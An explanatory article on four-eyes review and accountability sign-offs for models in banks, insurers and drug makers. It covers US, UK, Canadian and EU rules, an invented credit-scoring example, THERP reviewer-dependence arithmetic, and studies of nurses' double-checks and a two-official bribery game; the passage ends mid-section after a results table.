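# Four-eyes review and accountability signatures in regulated AI model governance

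## What four-eyes review of a model is and which rules call for it

Four-eyes review, named for the two pairs of eyes involved, requires a second person to check and approve a model, change or decision before it takes effect. Banks, insurers, drug makers and other firms that answer to a public supervisor apply it to the statistical and machine-learning models they depend on. They usually also keep a written record of who built the model, who tested it, who approved its use, what has changed since, and when it must be reviewed again. Some firms do this because the law requires it, others because a supervisor expects it or because they have long handled money the same way.

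### Models and model risk

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) defined a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into estimates. A credit-scoring model fits this definition. It takes facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and estimates how likely that person is to fall behind on a loan. If the lender refuses everyone above 7%, an applicant with an estimate of 9% is refused, possibly without any employee having looked at the application.

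A supervisor's definition of a model determines which software gets a reviewer. The 2011 US definition, in SR 11-7, included methods based partly or wholly on expert judgment if they produced a number. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 and is narrower. It covers only "complex" methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, and generative AI. Canada's definition is broader. *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the federal supervisor of Canadian banks and insurers, includes methods that use judgmental assumptions as well as statistics and machine learning. A points table that loan officers drew up from experience would probably count as a model in Canada but probably not in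 the United States.

Model risk is the risk of harm or loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used. A developer might mistake annual incomes for monthly ones, making all applicants appear to earn twelve times as much as they do. Or a manager might use a sound model for the wrong product, such as applying a score developed on personal loans to mortgages. Checking the code won't reveal this kind of misuse, which is one reason firms write down what each model is for.

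Supervisors mostly define model risk in terms of harm to the firm. The Federal Reserve now refers to adverse financial consequences, and OSFI refers to financial impact on the institution through losses, low capital or a damaged reputation. Neither definition explicitly includes the harm to a person wrongly refused a loan because of a model, although OSFI lists customer impacts among the factors a firm can consider when rating a model's risk.

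A second person should review a model because its developer is badly placed to question their own choices. Developers use a good deal of judgment in picking the data, assumptions and method, and the Federal Reserve points out that these choices all affect how risky the model is. Unlike a clerk's mistyped payment, which harms one customer, a mistake in a scoring model recurs in every application until somebody notices. By then, the people who built and approved the model may have changed jobs, and without a written record, nobody left at the firm can explain why it was put into use.

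### Where the second pair of eyes comes from

Four-eyes review is older than models. Its banking form is maker-checker, in which one person prepares a transaction, such as a transfer, and a different person authorises it before the money moves. Cheques that need two signatures work on the same principle, as do vaults whose combination is split between two employees. Accountants call this separation of duties, meaning that the person who authorises a payment should not also hold the cash and keep the books.

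Armed forces have a similar rule for dangerous equipment. When a launch order reaches a US Minuteman missile crew, two officers compare its code with one in a sealed envelope, kept in a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one of the locks. They then turn two keys at the same time, in slots too far apart for one person to reach both, and a crew in another launch centre has to go through the same steps before the missile can launch. The US Air Force also expects each of the two people to know the task well enough to spot a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. These steps confirm that the order is genuine but don't assess whether it is sensible.

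Model review needs both kinds of check, but it differs from earlier forms of four-eyes review in what the second person agrees to. A checker who authorises a payment can see that payment, whereas someone who approves a scoring model agrees in advance to thousands of decisions about future applicants and will never see most of those decisions.

### Three aims

Most people think of four-eyes review as a way to catch errors. This takes a second person with the expertise to judge the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get it changed. US supervisors call this combination "effective challenge".

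Four-eyes review has a separate aim of preventing one person from acting alone. A developer might slip in a change that makes a model look better before bonus season, or a manager might put an untested version into use to meet a deadline. The second person's skill matters less for this purpose, but they must have real power to refuse the change, and the firm's software must block it until they agree.

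Long after a model is approved, an auditor, a court or a refused applicant may ask who made the decision. To answer, the firm needs a record made at the time of the approval, with a name, a date and a version number. The second reviewer's competence hardly matters for this purpose.

An arrangement can easily achieve one of these aims and miss the others. A manager who approves every model without reading about it creates a clear record of who decided but catches no errors. A colleague who notices a serious mistake informally has caught an error, but has no power to stop the model and leaves no record of the check. Sign-offs (recorded acts by which named people approve something and accept a stated responsibility for it) are therefore good evidence of who decided, which is the third aim, but weak evidence that errors were caught, which is the first.

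### The people and the record

OSFI sets out the roles more fully than the US agencies do. The model owner coordinates a model's development, deployment and monitoring and maintains its documentation. The developer designs the model and documents the method. The reviewer examines the model's concepts, inputs, assumptions and performance. The approver has the authority to allow the model into use, typically after considering the reviewer's findings. The model user relies on the output to make business decisions.

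The model's owner may also be its developer or user, but OSFI asks that the review process be independent of the people who built the model. The firm can bring in an outside party to do the review. The reviewer reports on whether the model is sound and recommends for or against it. The approver decides whether the firm will use it, and may approve it despite known weaknesses if the firm has put compensating measures in place or if those involved with the model can justify its use.

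OSFI lists seventeen fields that a firm should record about its models. Six apply to every model the firm identifies. The other eleven apply only to models with more than negligible risk, which go into the firm's model inventory. The table shows all seventeen fields for an invented lender's credit-scoring model, version 3.2, as of the end of March 2026.

| Field in E-23 | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model ID | CS-014 |
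| Name, key features and use | Personal loan score; estimates the chance that an applicant falls behind on repayments within 12 months |
| Risk rating | High |
| Owner | Joan Keller, head of personal lending |
| Developer | Pavel Novak, credit analytics |
| Origin | Internally developed |
| Version | 3.2 |
| Date of deployment | 16 March 2026 |
| Reviewer | Anita Rao, model validation |
| Approver | Martin Hale, chief risk officer |
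| Dependencies | Credit bureau feed; income verification service |
| Data sources | The lender's own loan applications and repayments, 2019 to 2024 |
| Approved uses | Deciding applications for unsecured personal loans |
| Limitations | Weak on applicants with under a year of credit history; a loan officer decides those cases |
| Most recent review | 5 March 2026 |
| Monitoring status | Within thresholds, no exceptions |
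| Next review date | 12 March 2027 |

Martin Hale approved the model on 12 March 2026. The table omits that date because OSFI's minimum list has a field for the approver but none for the approval date, a signature or the approver's reasons. A lender that wants those has to add them. This lender has chosen to name people, but OSFI's definitions let a unit fill any of the roles and a committee act as approver, so a firm could complete every line without naming an individual.

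In June 2026 the lender changes the model to version 3.3, and on 4 September 2026 the model refuses an applicant. If nobody has updated the record by then, anyone who checks it to find out who was accountable for the refusal will see four names attached to version 3.2.

### Which rules are law and which are guidance

The EU's AI Act and the US drug-manufacturing rules are binding law. The American, British and Canadian texts on models in banks are guidance, in which supervisors describe what they regard as good practice. A bank that deals regularly with its supervisor has good reason to take guidance seriously, but departing from it is not in itself illegal.

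#### United States: SR 11-7 and SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7 in April 2011 together with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third federal bank supervisor, adopted the same text in 2017. The Federal Reserve applied SR 11-7 to all the banks it supervised, with allowance for size and complexity. Under SR 11-7, the staff who carried out validation, the independent assessment of a model, were generally supposed to have no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed. Where developers did some of the testing themselves, an independent party had to review that work critically.

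The three agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) records that the OCC withdrew other papers the same day, including its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. If the invented lender is a large American bank, it approved version 3.2 under SR 11-7 and version 3.3 under SR 26-2.

The new text states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", so an examiner cannot fault a bank merely for departing from the guidance on independent review. A footnote adds that the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. An examiner could therefore still act if weak review had led to an unsafe practice.

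The agencies had already written into their own regulations in 2021 that examiners would not criticise a bank for failing to comply with guidance, and they cite those regulations in the same footnote as the disclaimer. The changes in scope and wording may therefore matter more than the disclaimer. The Federal Reserve now expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to a smaller bank with many complex models. Under the 2011 guidance, banks "should" maintain an inventory of their models, which is described in the 2026 guidance as "common industry practice". The quality of validation now depends on how rigorous the review is "rather than on organizational structure", which gives a bank more freedom to decide where in the organisation to place its reviewers. The agencies still describe independent challenge as part of sound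 practice and still want a bank to set out which individuals are responsible for each stage of a model's life.

#### United Kingdom: SS1/23

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published *SS1/23* (2023) on 17 May 2023, and it took effect a year later. It is a supervisory statement, so it sets expectations rather than rules. The second of its five principles covers governance, and the fourth covers independent validation. Under the governance principle, as summarised in the PRA's *Overview of the principles*, the board should approve the firm's policy on model risk and appoint an accountable individual to put it into practice. The firm should also give overall responsibility to a suitable holder of a senior management function, under the UK's separate regime for senior managers.

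The PRA's policy statement *PS6/23* (2023) limits the final policy to firms with approval to use internal models. These are banks, building societies and certain investment firms that calculate the capital they must hold with their own models instead of the regulator's standard formulas. For these firms, the expectations cover every kind of model that informs business decisions, including models they buy. A covered bank's loan-scoring model counts even if it plays no part in the capital calculation.

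Under an amendment in the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), effective 23 April 2026, a firm does not have to meet SS1/23 to get internal model approval. A firm that receives its first such permission has twelve months from then to comply. The PRA presents this as a clarification, not a change of policy. In the same notice, it also asked firms with internal models to assess their stress-testing practices against SS1/23. This slightly widened the statement's scope in the same year that American supervisors loosened their own guidance.

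#### Canada: Guideline E-23

E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027, and as of December 2026 Canadian firms are still preparing for it. The guideline is principles-based and uses "should" throughout. It covers more kinds of institution than the British statement. OSFI applies it, in proportion to size and risk, to all federally regulated financial institutions, including life insurers, property and casualty insurers, trust and loan companies and the Canadian branches of foreign banks. A Canadian lender with the record above would reach its next review date seven weeks before the guideline takes effect.

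#### European Union: the AI Act

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds firms directly in every member state. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Those listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* include AI that assesses individuals' creditworthiness and AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

Those duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union amended the Act that July through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Under the amended Act, a high-risk system that a private firm puts into service before the relevant date has to meet the high-risk duties only if its design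 changes significantly afterwards. A European lender could therefore keep using version 3.3 into 2028 without meeting them, then have to meet them because version 4.0 changed the design significantly.

The European Commission's *Article 14* contains a four-eyes rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border work where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The rule does not extend to credit scoring, where the Act requires more generally that people be able to oversee the system and override its output. It also applies to single outputs, whereas bank guidance is mostly about approving the model.

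The Act's requirements for written records go further. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to include the system's version, the relevant changes over its life, and test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons". The European Commission's *Article 17* also requires an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and staff. Banks and insurers can satisfy most of Article 17 by complying with the EU's existing rules on internal governance for financial firms, but they still need the Act's own arrangements for risk management, monitoring after release and reporting serious incidents.

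#### United States: drug manufacturing

The Food and Drug Administration's good manufacturing practice rules (21 CFR Part 211) are the oldest of these regimes and in some ways the strictest. If a company breaks them when making a drug, the drug is legally adulterated even if nothing is wrong with it. The rules apply to a model when a company uses it to make or test a drug, for instance to predict from sensor readings whether a batch meets its specification, although they don't mention models specifically.

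The rules require two people for certain steps. One person prepares, dates and signs the master production record, the recipe for a drug, and a second person independently checks, dates and signs it. Similarly, one person adds each ingredient to a batch and another verifies the addition. If automated equipment adds the ingredient, the rules require only one person, who verifies the addition.

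## How a second reviewer catches errors

The review of a model starts with the developers' documentation. OSFI expects it to explain how to set up and run the model, how the developers created and maintain its data, what they assumed, which method they used and where people should not rely on the result. If the model uses expert judgment, the documentation should also record who the experts were and how their input affects the output. The developers also include the results of their own tests.

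At the invented lender, Pavel Novak hands version 3.2 to Anita Rao in January 2026. His file contains the code, the loan records from 2019 to 2024 and a statement that the model is for deciding applications for unsecured personal loans. Novak built the model on loans made up to the end of 2023 and kept back those from 2024 to test its predictions against repayments he hadn't used to build it. Statisticians call this out-of-time testing. In out-of-sample testing, the cases kept back come from the same years as the rest, so the test is easier because lending conditions haven't changed in between. The Federal Reserve lists both among the tests developers may run.

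A lender that buys its scoring model may receive much less information about it, since vendors sometimes withhold code, data or methods as trade secrets. Smaller lenders are most likely to be in this position. In some countries they are working with AI providers to develop credit-scoring tools, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation paper from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities. The reviewer of a bought model must rely more on how accurate its predictions are for the lender's own customers.

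### What the reviewer tests

Rao needs to find the mistakes that Novak's tests couldn't have revealed. Rerunning those tests and getting the same results would only confirm that he reported them correctly.

Rao starts with the concept behind the model. A lender learns how people repay only if it lends to them, so version 3.2 contains no direct evidence about the people the lender refused between 2019 and 2024. Novak must have assumed something about them, and Rao has to decide whether the assumption was reasonable. Some machine-learning models have little theory to examine, and the Federal Reserve suggests that it may be more practical to compare them with another model or measure how they arrive at their output. Rao might build a simple scoring model from five inputs. If version 3.2 barely outperforms it, she can ask what the extra complexity is for. She can also investigate applicants whom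 the two models score very differently.

Rao then checks the data. OSFI wants data free of material errors, representative of the people the model will score, and traceable to their source. If some incomes are monthly figures in a column of annual ones, the code will run without an error, and all of Novak's tests will include the same mistake. Rao has a better chance of finding it if she compares the recorded incomes in a few hundred applications with the original payslips.

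To test outcomes, Rao compares the model's predictions with what borrowers did. Suppose the model gave 2,000 of the 2024 loans an average risk of 5%, so about 100 of those borrowers should have fallen behind within a year. If 160 did, the actual rate was 8%, above the 7% cut-off at which the lender refuses people. Chance alone would rarely push the count past 120. Either the model underestimates this group's risk or 2024 was an unusually bad year, and she would have to work out which.

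A model with good overall results can still work badly for one group, so Rao also tests the limits of use. She separates out applicants with under a year of credit history and finds that the model's predictions for them are little better than guesses. The limitation in the lender's model record comes from this finding.

The depth of a review depends on the model's risk rating. OSFI therefore includes confirming or challenging that rating among the reviewer's possible tasks, which makes it harder for an owner to get a light review by rating a model as low risk. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that material risk can remain even after a rigorous review.

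### From findings to a decision

Neither OSFI nor the Federal Reserve sets a scale for grading findings, so firms write their own. The invented lender uses three grades. A high finding blocks approval until the developer fixes the problem, a medium one allows restricted use with a deadline for fixing it, and a low one is recorded. Monthly incomes entered in the annual column would be a high finding, because they distort the score of every affected applicant. The model's weakness on short credit histories is a medium finding, and a gap in the user instructions is a low one.

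The grade depends on how the lender uses the model. If the lender wanted to lend to students, most of whom have short credit histories, the same weakness would be graded high. High grades delay launches, so model owners have a reason to argue for lower ones, and a firm should settle in advance who makes the final decision.

On 5 March Rao reports her findings and recommends approval on the condition that loan officers decide applications from people with less than a year of credit history. Martin Hale accepts this on 12 March. Without the condition, the lender could have used the model for every personal loan application. The lender's software now has to send the excluded applicants to a loan officer, and somebody has to test that it does before the model goes live on 16 March. Otherwise the model may score people it can't score well.

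If Hale had refused, version 3.2 would have gone back to Novak and the lender would have kept using version 3.1. Refusing a new version isn't always the cautious choice, because the older one may be worse.

A bank may also urgently need to use a model before anyone has finished validating it. The Federal Reserve accepts this if the bank pays closer attention to the model's limitations, tells the relevant people about them, and considers controls such as limits on use or closer monitoring.

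### What effective challenge requires

Supervisors want the reviewer to have expertise, independence and organisational standing, the three requirements of effective challenge. Expertise has to cover the type of model under review. A good statistician who had never worked on lending might not notice that the data contain nothing about refused applicants. Standing means being able to get changes made. If Joan Keller, who runs personal lending, can launch version 3.2 over Rao's objections without justifying the decision to anyone, Rao's findings are only advice.

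Independence is harder to define. The 2026 guidance refers to "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity" but doesn't specify how much is sufficient. The San Francisco Fed, summarising the 2011 guidance, described effective challenge as a combination of incentives, competence and influence. "Incentives" is a more useful term here than "independence" because it includes what the reviewer stands to lose. Rao could work in a separate department and still lose part of her bonus if the launch is late.

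The Federal Reserve's definition of effective challenge also includes producing appropriate changes, so an auditor can check whether a reviewer's work has led to any. If a reviewer has examined forty models and none changed as a result, the developers may be exceptionally good, but it's more likely that the reviewer's challenge is weak.

### Whether the reviewer needs a separate boss

There is a good argument for the 2026 guidance's view that the rigour of a review matters and the reviewer's department does not. A separate department can still do a poor review, and the people who understand a specialised model best often work close to its developers. Small lenders may have only two or three such people. *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, an article from the US financial industry association ProSight, applies the same reasoning to outside reviewers, whose work a bank can defend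 if they have the expertise and authority to challenge the developers.

Separate reporting lines are meant to protect reviewers from pressure. If Rao and Novak both worked for Keller, whose results depend on lending more, Rao would be criticising a colleague's work to a boss who wants it launched. She might report a serious error but grade it medium. The Federal Reserve acknowledges this problem elsewhere in the same guidance, giving the misaligned incentives of development and validation groups as an example of a conflict of interest. Reporting lines are also easier for an outsider to check than rigour. A bank that breaks up its validation department may also find it slow and expensive to rebuild.

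For a high-risk model like version 3.2, the separate reporting line seems worth keeping. It makes errors easier for the reviewer to report, although it does little to help her find them. For a low-risk model, such as a forecast of call-centre traffic, a careful colleague on the same team would probably be enough.

### Two laws that require a second person for a single act

Some laws require a second person each time somebody performs a particular act, and two of them treat machines very differently.

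Article 14(5) of the AI Act sets a four-eyes rule for remote biometric identification. If a camera system matches a face in a railway station to a name on a watchlist, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone approaches the traveller. Lawmakers can waive the rule for police and border forces, which are among the most likely users of such systems.

Under section 211.101 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a second person must examine each container of a drug ingredient that staff have measured out for manufacturing. The reviewer checks that the quality control unit released the ingredient, that the weight or measure matches the batch record, and that the container is correctly identified.

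Automated equipment can replace one of the two people here, as it can when staff add an ingredient to a batch. Section 211.68 of the Code of Federal Regulations allows this if one person checks that the equipment performed the operation properly. The Food and Drug Administration added this allowance to the rules in 2008, saying it had long interpreted them this way.

A face-matching system that proposes a name still needs two people to check the result, while a dispensing machine needs only one. The difference makes sense because a machine's output can be measured. If a container should hold 5 kilograms, the company can weigh it on scales tested against known weights. Deciding whether two photographs show the same person takes judgment, and a wrong answer can lead to the arrest of a stranger.

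Both laws separate the two people's work to some extent, but neither provision specifies whether the second person may know the first one's answer. This can greatly affect how many errors they catch.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose two people check a model and each, working alone, would miss 20% of its errors. If their misses are independent, the second person misses 20% of what the first one missed, so 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the errors get past both. The second reviewer cuts undetected errors by four-fifths.

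Two reviewers are independent if the second is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the first missed it. This is rarely true. Even reviewers who never meet tend to miss the same errors if some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses 20% overall, but both miss 0.25% of the easy errors and 12.25% of the hard ones. Together they miss 6.25% of all errors, rather than the 4% expected if they were independent.

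Nuclear engineers have a standard way of estimating this effect, called the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Swain and Guttmann presented it in a 1980 draft of *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, which they completed in 1983. They considered full independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual". They considered complete dependence, in which the checker misses every error the worker made, less unusual but still uncommon. They defined three levels of dependence between these extremes.

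Each THERP formula uses the second reviewer's own miss rate, *n*, to give the chance that they miss an error the first reviewer has already missed. Multiplying that chance by the first reviewer's miss rate gives the share of errors that both miss. The 20% and 40% in the table are illustrative, not measurements of real model reviewers.

| Dependence | Second reviewer's miss rate after a first miss | Both miss, if each alone misses 20% | Both miss, if each alone misses 40% |
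|---|---|---|---|
| None | *n* | 4% | 16% |
| Low | (1 + 19*n*)/20 | 4.8% | 17.2% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*n*)/7 | 6.3% | 19.4% |
| High | (1 + *n*)/2 | 12% | 28% |
| Complete | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Under the moderate-dependence formula, the second reviewer is certain to miss one-seventh of the errors that the first reviewer missed, and misses the rest at the usual rate of 20%. The second reviewer therefore misses about 31% of the errors that the first missed. Because the first reviewer misses 20% of all errors, both reviewers miss about 6.3% of them. The share certain to be missed is one-twentieth for low dependence and one-half for high dependence.

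The last column shows what happens if each reviewer relaxes because the other one is there. Novak and Rao might both skip a tedious check, each expecting the other to catch any mistake. If each misses 40% of errors, together they miss 19.4% with moderate dependence, barely less than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss alone. With high dependence they miss 28%, so the lender would do better with one careful reviewer.

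The level of dependence also determines how much less careful the two reviewers can become before the second adds no benefit. With no dependence, each person's miss rate could rise from 20% to almost 45% before the pair missed more errors than one careful reviewer. With high dependence, the limit is about 31%.

### How far to trust the formulas

Swain and Guttmann chose their dependence levels because the results looked realistic. They had earlier tried placing low, moderate and high about a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way from independence to complete dependence, but dropped this because the jump from none to low was much too large. They called the new values interim. Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts still use them more than forty years later.

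Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from records of student operators starting up a simulated nuclear reactor. They counted how often someone who failed at one step also failed at a later one. For the eight pairs of steps in their published example, the estimates ran from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14%. This is weak evidence that THERP underestimates dependence, because each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, and a pair with no joint failures would have given an estimate of zero. The same student also performed both steps, so the results are limited evidence about dependence between two different people.

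The formulas may be too pessimistic for model review. THERP covers small actions, such as pressing buttons and turning switches, and treats dependence between them as normal. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) write in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, a manual for risk analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that dependence is the exception in larger groups of tasks. They want analysts to find a psychological reason before assuming dependence, usually a mistaken view of the situation that carries over from one task to the next. The NRC published a newer model in 2021, in which analysts examine how the failure of one action changes the circumstances of later ones.

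A model review takes days or weeks and includes many tasks, so it looks more like the larger case. But Rao reads Novak's explanation of the model before she tests anything, so she can easily adopt any mistaken view in it. The exact percentages in the table deserve little confidence, but the general pattern doesn't rely on them. Dependence between the reviewers and relaxed effort can remove most of the benefit of a second reviewer.

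### What makes two people miss the same error

Shared data are the most obvious reason a second reviewer misses an error. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a taxpayer who hands an accountant a false but believable record of expenses. The accountant cannot discover the error, even with perfect arithmetic. Rao has the same problem if she tests version 3.2 only on the income table Novak prepared.

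In another of Swain and Guttmann's examples, a technician sets up test equipment and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. A faulty set-up spoils all three calibrations. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of a faulty set-up at 1 in 100, and judged that nine times out of ten the technician would become suspicious when the second instrument also needed adjusting. This leaves a 1 in 1,000 chance that all three calibrations are wrong. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong and the mistakes were independent, the chance would be 1 in a million. A reviewer who runs three tests on one faulty dataset has much the same problem.

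Shared training has a similar effect. Swain and Guttmann expected dependence to rise with similarity in status, training and responsibility. If Rao and Novak learned credit scoring on the same course, they may both regard a doubtful assumption about refused applicants as standard practice. Extra care would not help, because neither would see anything to check.

The second reviewer may also know the first one's verdict. A reviewer who reads that a colleague found the data sound will tend to look for confirmation and feel safe stopping early. Whaley and colleagues consider dependence between checker and operator likely when the two know and trust each other and the checker doesn't have to fill in a form. A form helps because the checker has to record something of their own.

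Most of the remedies give the second person a different way to reach the answer. Someone who adds up a column of figures from top to bottom twice is likely to repeat a mistake, such as reading a badly written 3 as an 8. Adding from the bottom up the second time makes a repeat less likely, and waiting a day nearly removes the problem for arithmetic. Waiting doesn't help with an ambiguous instruction, which the same person will probably misread again. Rao can draw her own sample from the loan system, build her own simple model and write down what she expects to find before opening Novak's results. These steps take time, and a firm that has promised a launch date will be tempted to drop them.

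Adding more reviewers is a poor substitute for making them independent. In SPAR-H, the method that Whaley and colleagues explain, analysts assume at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high dependence for a third, unless they have a compelling reason not to. The assumption is meant for checkers who watch an operator work, but a committee looking at the same slides is similar. At those minimum levels, if each reviewer alone would miss 20% of errors, adding a third reduces the share that all of them miss from 6.3% to 3.8%. Three fully independent reviewers would all miss 0.8%.

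## What studies of two-person checking have found

Researchers have tested two-person checking in hospital wards, laboratory bribery games and bank lending. None of these studies examined model review, so they apply to Rao's work only by analogy. Rao's position is much like that of a risk manager who reads a mortgage file prepared by someone paid to lend, but not like that of a nurse who glances at a colleague's syringe.

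### Independent and prompted checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a drug before a patient gets it. Suppose a child needs 4 millilitres of a medicine and the first nurse draws up 5 by mistake. In an independent check, the second nurse reads the prescription and works out the dose alone before looking at the syringe. In what researchers call a "primed" check, the first nurse holds up the syringe and asks the second to confirm that it contains 5 millilitres. It does, so the second nurse agrees and the child gets the wrong dose.

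At a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney, researchers shadowed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients over 22 weeks in 2016. Hospital policy required an independent check for most drugs and explained in detail what independence meant, with a flow chart. Of the 3,563 doses that needed an independent check, 36 (1%) got one. Another 3,296 (92.5%) got a prompted check, and nurses skipped or didn't finish the check for the other 231.

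A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a second check and 71 without. Those rates are high because the count includes minor departures from hospital policy or the manufacturer's instructions, and a single dose could have several. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the researchers estimated that a second check lowered the odds of an error by 11%. The plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so they couldn't distinguish this from no effect.

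The comparison has weaknesses. Only 231 doses lacked a full check, and nurses may have skipped it when the dose looked simple. Nurses probably also took more care while someone was watching. Still, these figures make a large benefit from prompted checks unlikely. The researchers couldn't say whether independent checks work, because there were only 36, too few to analyse.

Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for a colleague. Across the hospital, the checks took about 133 nurse-hours a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

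### What earlier and later hospital studies add

The evidence from other hospitals is limited. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, searched five databases and found 13 studies that met their criteria. Seven of these compared error rates with and without a second check, and none measured harm to patients. The reviewers rated only three of the 13 as good.

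In the largest trial they found, wards for elderly patients in Australia switched between single and double checks over 46 weeks and 129,234 doses. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks, a fall of more than a quarter. But for some kinds of error, the researchers relied on voluntary incident reports. The Sydney observers, who watched in person, counted dozens of errors per hundred doses. Different drugs and definitions explain part of that gap, but the incident reports must have missed many errors.

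A second trial, of 5,238 insulin injections, has a worse flaw. Nurses in the double-check group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records of the single-check group for errors. This difference would make double-checking look better even if it did nothing. The apparent benefit also shrank enough that it could be due to chance once the researchers accounted for the same nurses giving many of the injections.

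The third trial took place in a simulator, where the researchers could plant errors and see who noticed them. Seven of the 21 pairs of nurses assigned to double-check caught a wrong dose, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check. All of the double-checkers and just over half of the single-checkers caught a wrong drug. However, the double-checkers handled insulin and the single-checkers handled the sedative midazolam, and nurses may be warier of insulin. Two-thirds of the double-checking pairs still missed the wrong dose, and in some pairs the first nurse had voiced a doubt that the second wrongly dismissed.

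The most favorable result for double-checking comes from a Finnish hospital where observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses. The odds of an error were 56% lower with a second check. But the study did not assign the checks at random, so nurses who double-checked may have been more careful in other ways.

Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether double-checking reduces errors. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses to Reduce Medication Administration* (2025), a later review, cites them for the stronger claim that double-checking as nurses do it is not effective. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, replied to them in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, arguing that a shortage of good studies is no reason to give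 up independent checks for the riskiest drugs. This seems right, but the Sydney nurses hardly ever performed independent checks.

Two simulations suggest that double-checks fail because staff skip steps or miss errors in the steps they do check. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* (2019), researchers recorded 29 errors that staff had made while ordering or preparing a drug and could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases the nurses checked the step that was wrong and passed it, and in the other 15 their check apparently didn't cover that step. Emergencies make checking harder, but staff skip steps in calmer conditions too. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a training exercise with planted hazards, the typical participant carried out only one of the seven items in a proper double-check, and fewer than half of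 participants checked the dose.

The Sydney researchers asked for a large randomised trial of independent checking. *Medical error in neonatal units* (2026) is a survey of 89 Italian units, so it can't replace such a trial. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of every drug were about as likely to report frequent errors as units with no such check. Units that checked only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with those that checked every drug. Partial checking is unlikely to be so much worse than none, so the difference is probably because some units are better than others at noticing and reporting their mistakes.

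*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026), a review of why nurses skip the procedure, lists interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check isn't needed. It also warns that a completed record doesn't establish that anyone checked independently or attentively. Nurses in Sydney were less likely to double-check with an electronic system than with paper charts. The electronic system required two nurses to log on to a computer together to sign off a check, and the researchers suspected that the extra time put them off.

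### Two officials and one bribe

A second person is also supposed to prevent misconduct, on the theory that a dishonest employee would need to find a dishonest partner. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich, who played ten rounds of a bribery game with the same partners. The instructions never mentioned bribery.

In each round, a briber could send up to 12 units of money, which the experimenter tripled before it reached an official. An official who accepted the money could then pay 4 units to give the briber 16, at a cost of 24 units to outsiders. In some sessions the outsiders were other participants, and in others the 24 units came out of a donation to Doctors without Borders. An official could keep the bribe and do nothing, but the briber would then have little reason to send more in the next round.

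In half the sessions, two officials decided together. Each first chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. The corrupt deal failed if they disagreed after that, so either official could veto it.

Pairs of officials were more corrupt than single officials, who completed a corrupt deal 25% of the time. If two such officials had decided independently, both would have agreed only about 6% of the time (0.25 × 0.25).

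| Who decided | Corrupt deals completed | Average bribe, out of 12 | Initial disagreements that ended in a corrupt deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official | 25% | 3.2 | Not applicable |
| Two officials, each receiving the full tripled bribe | 47% | 3.6 | 73% |
| Two officials sharing the tripled bribe | 42% | 4.2 | 53% |

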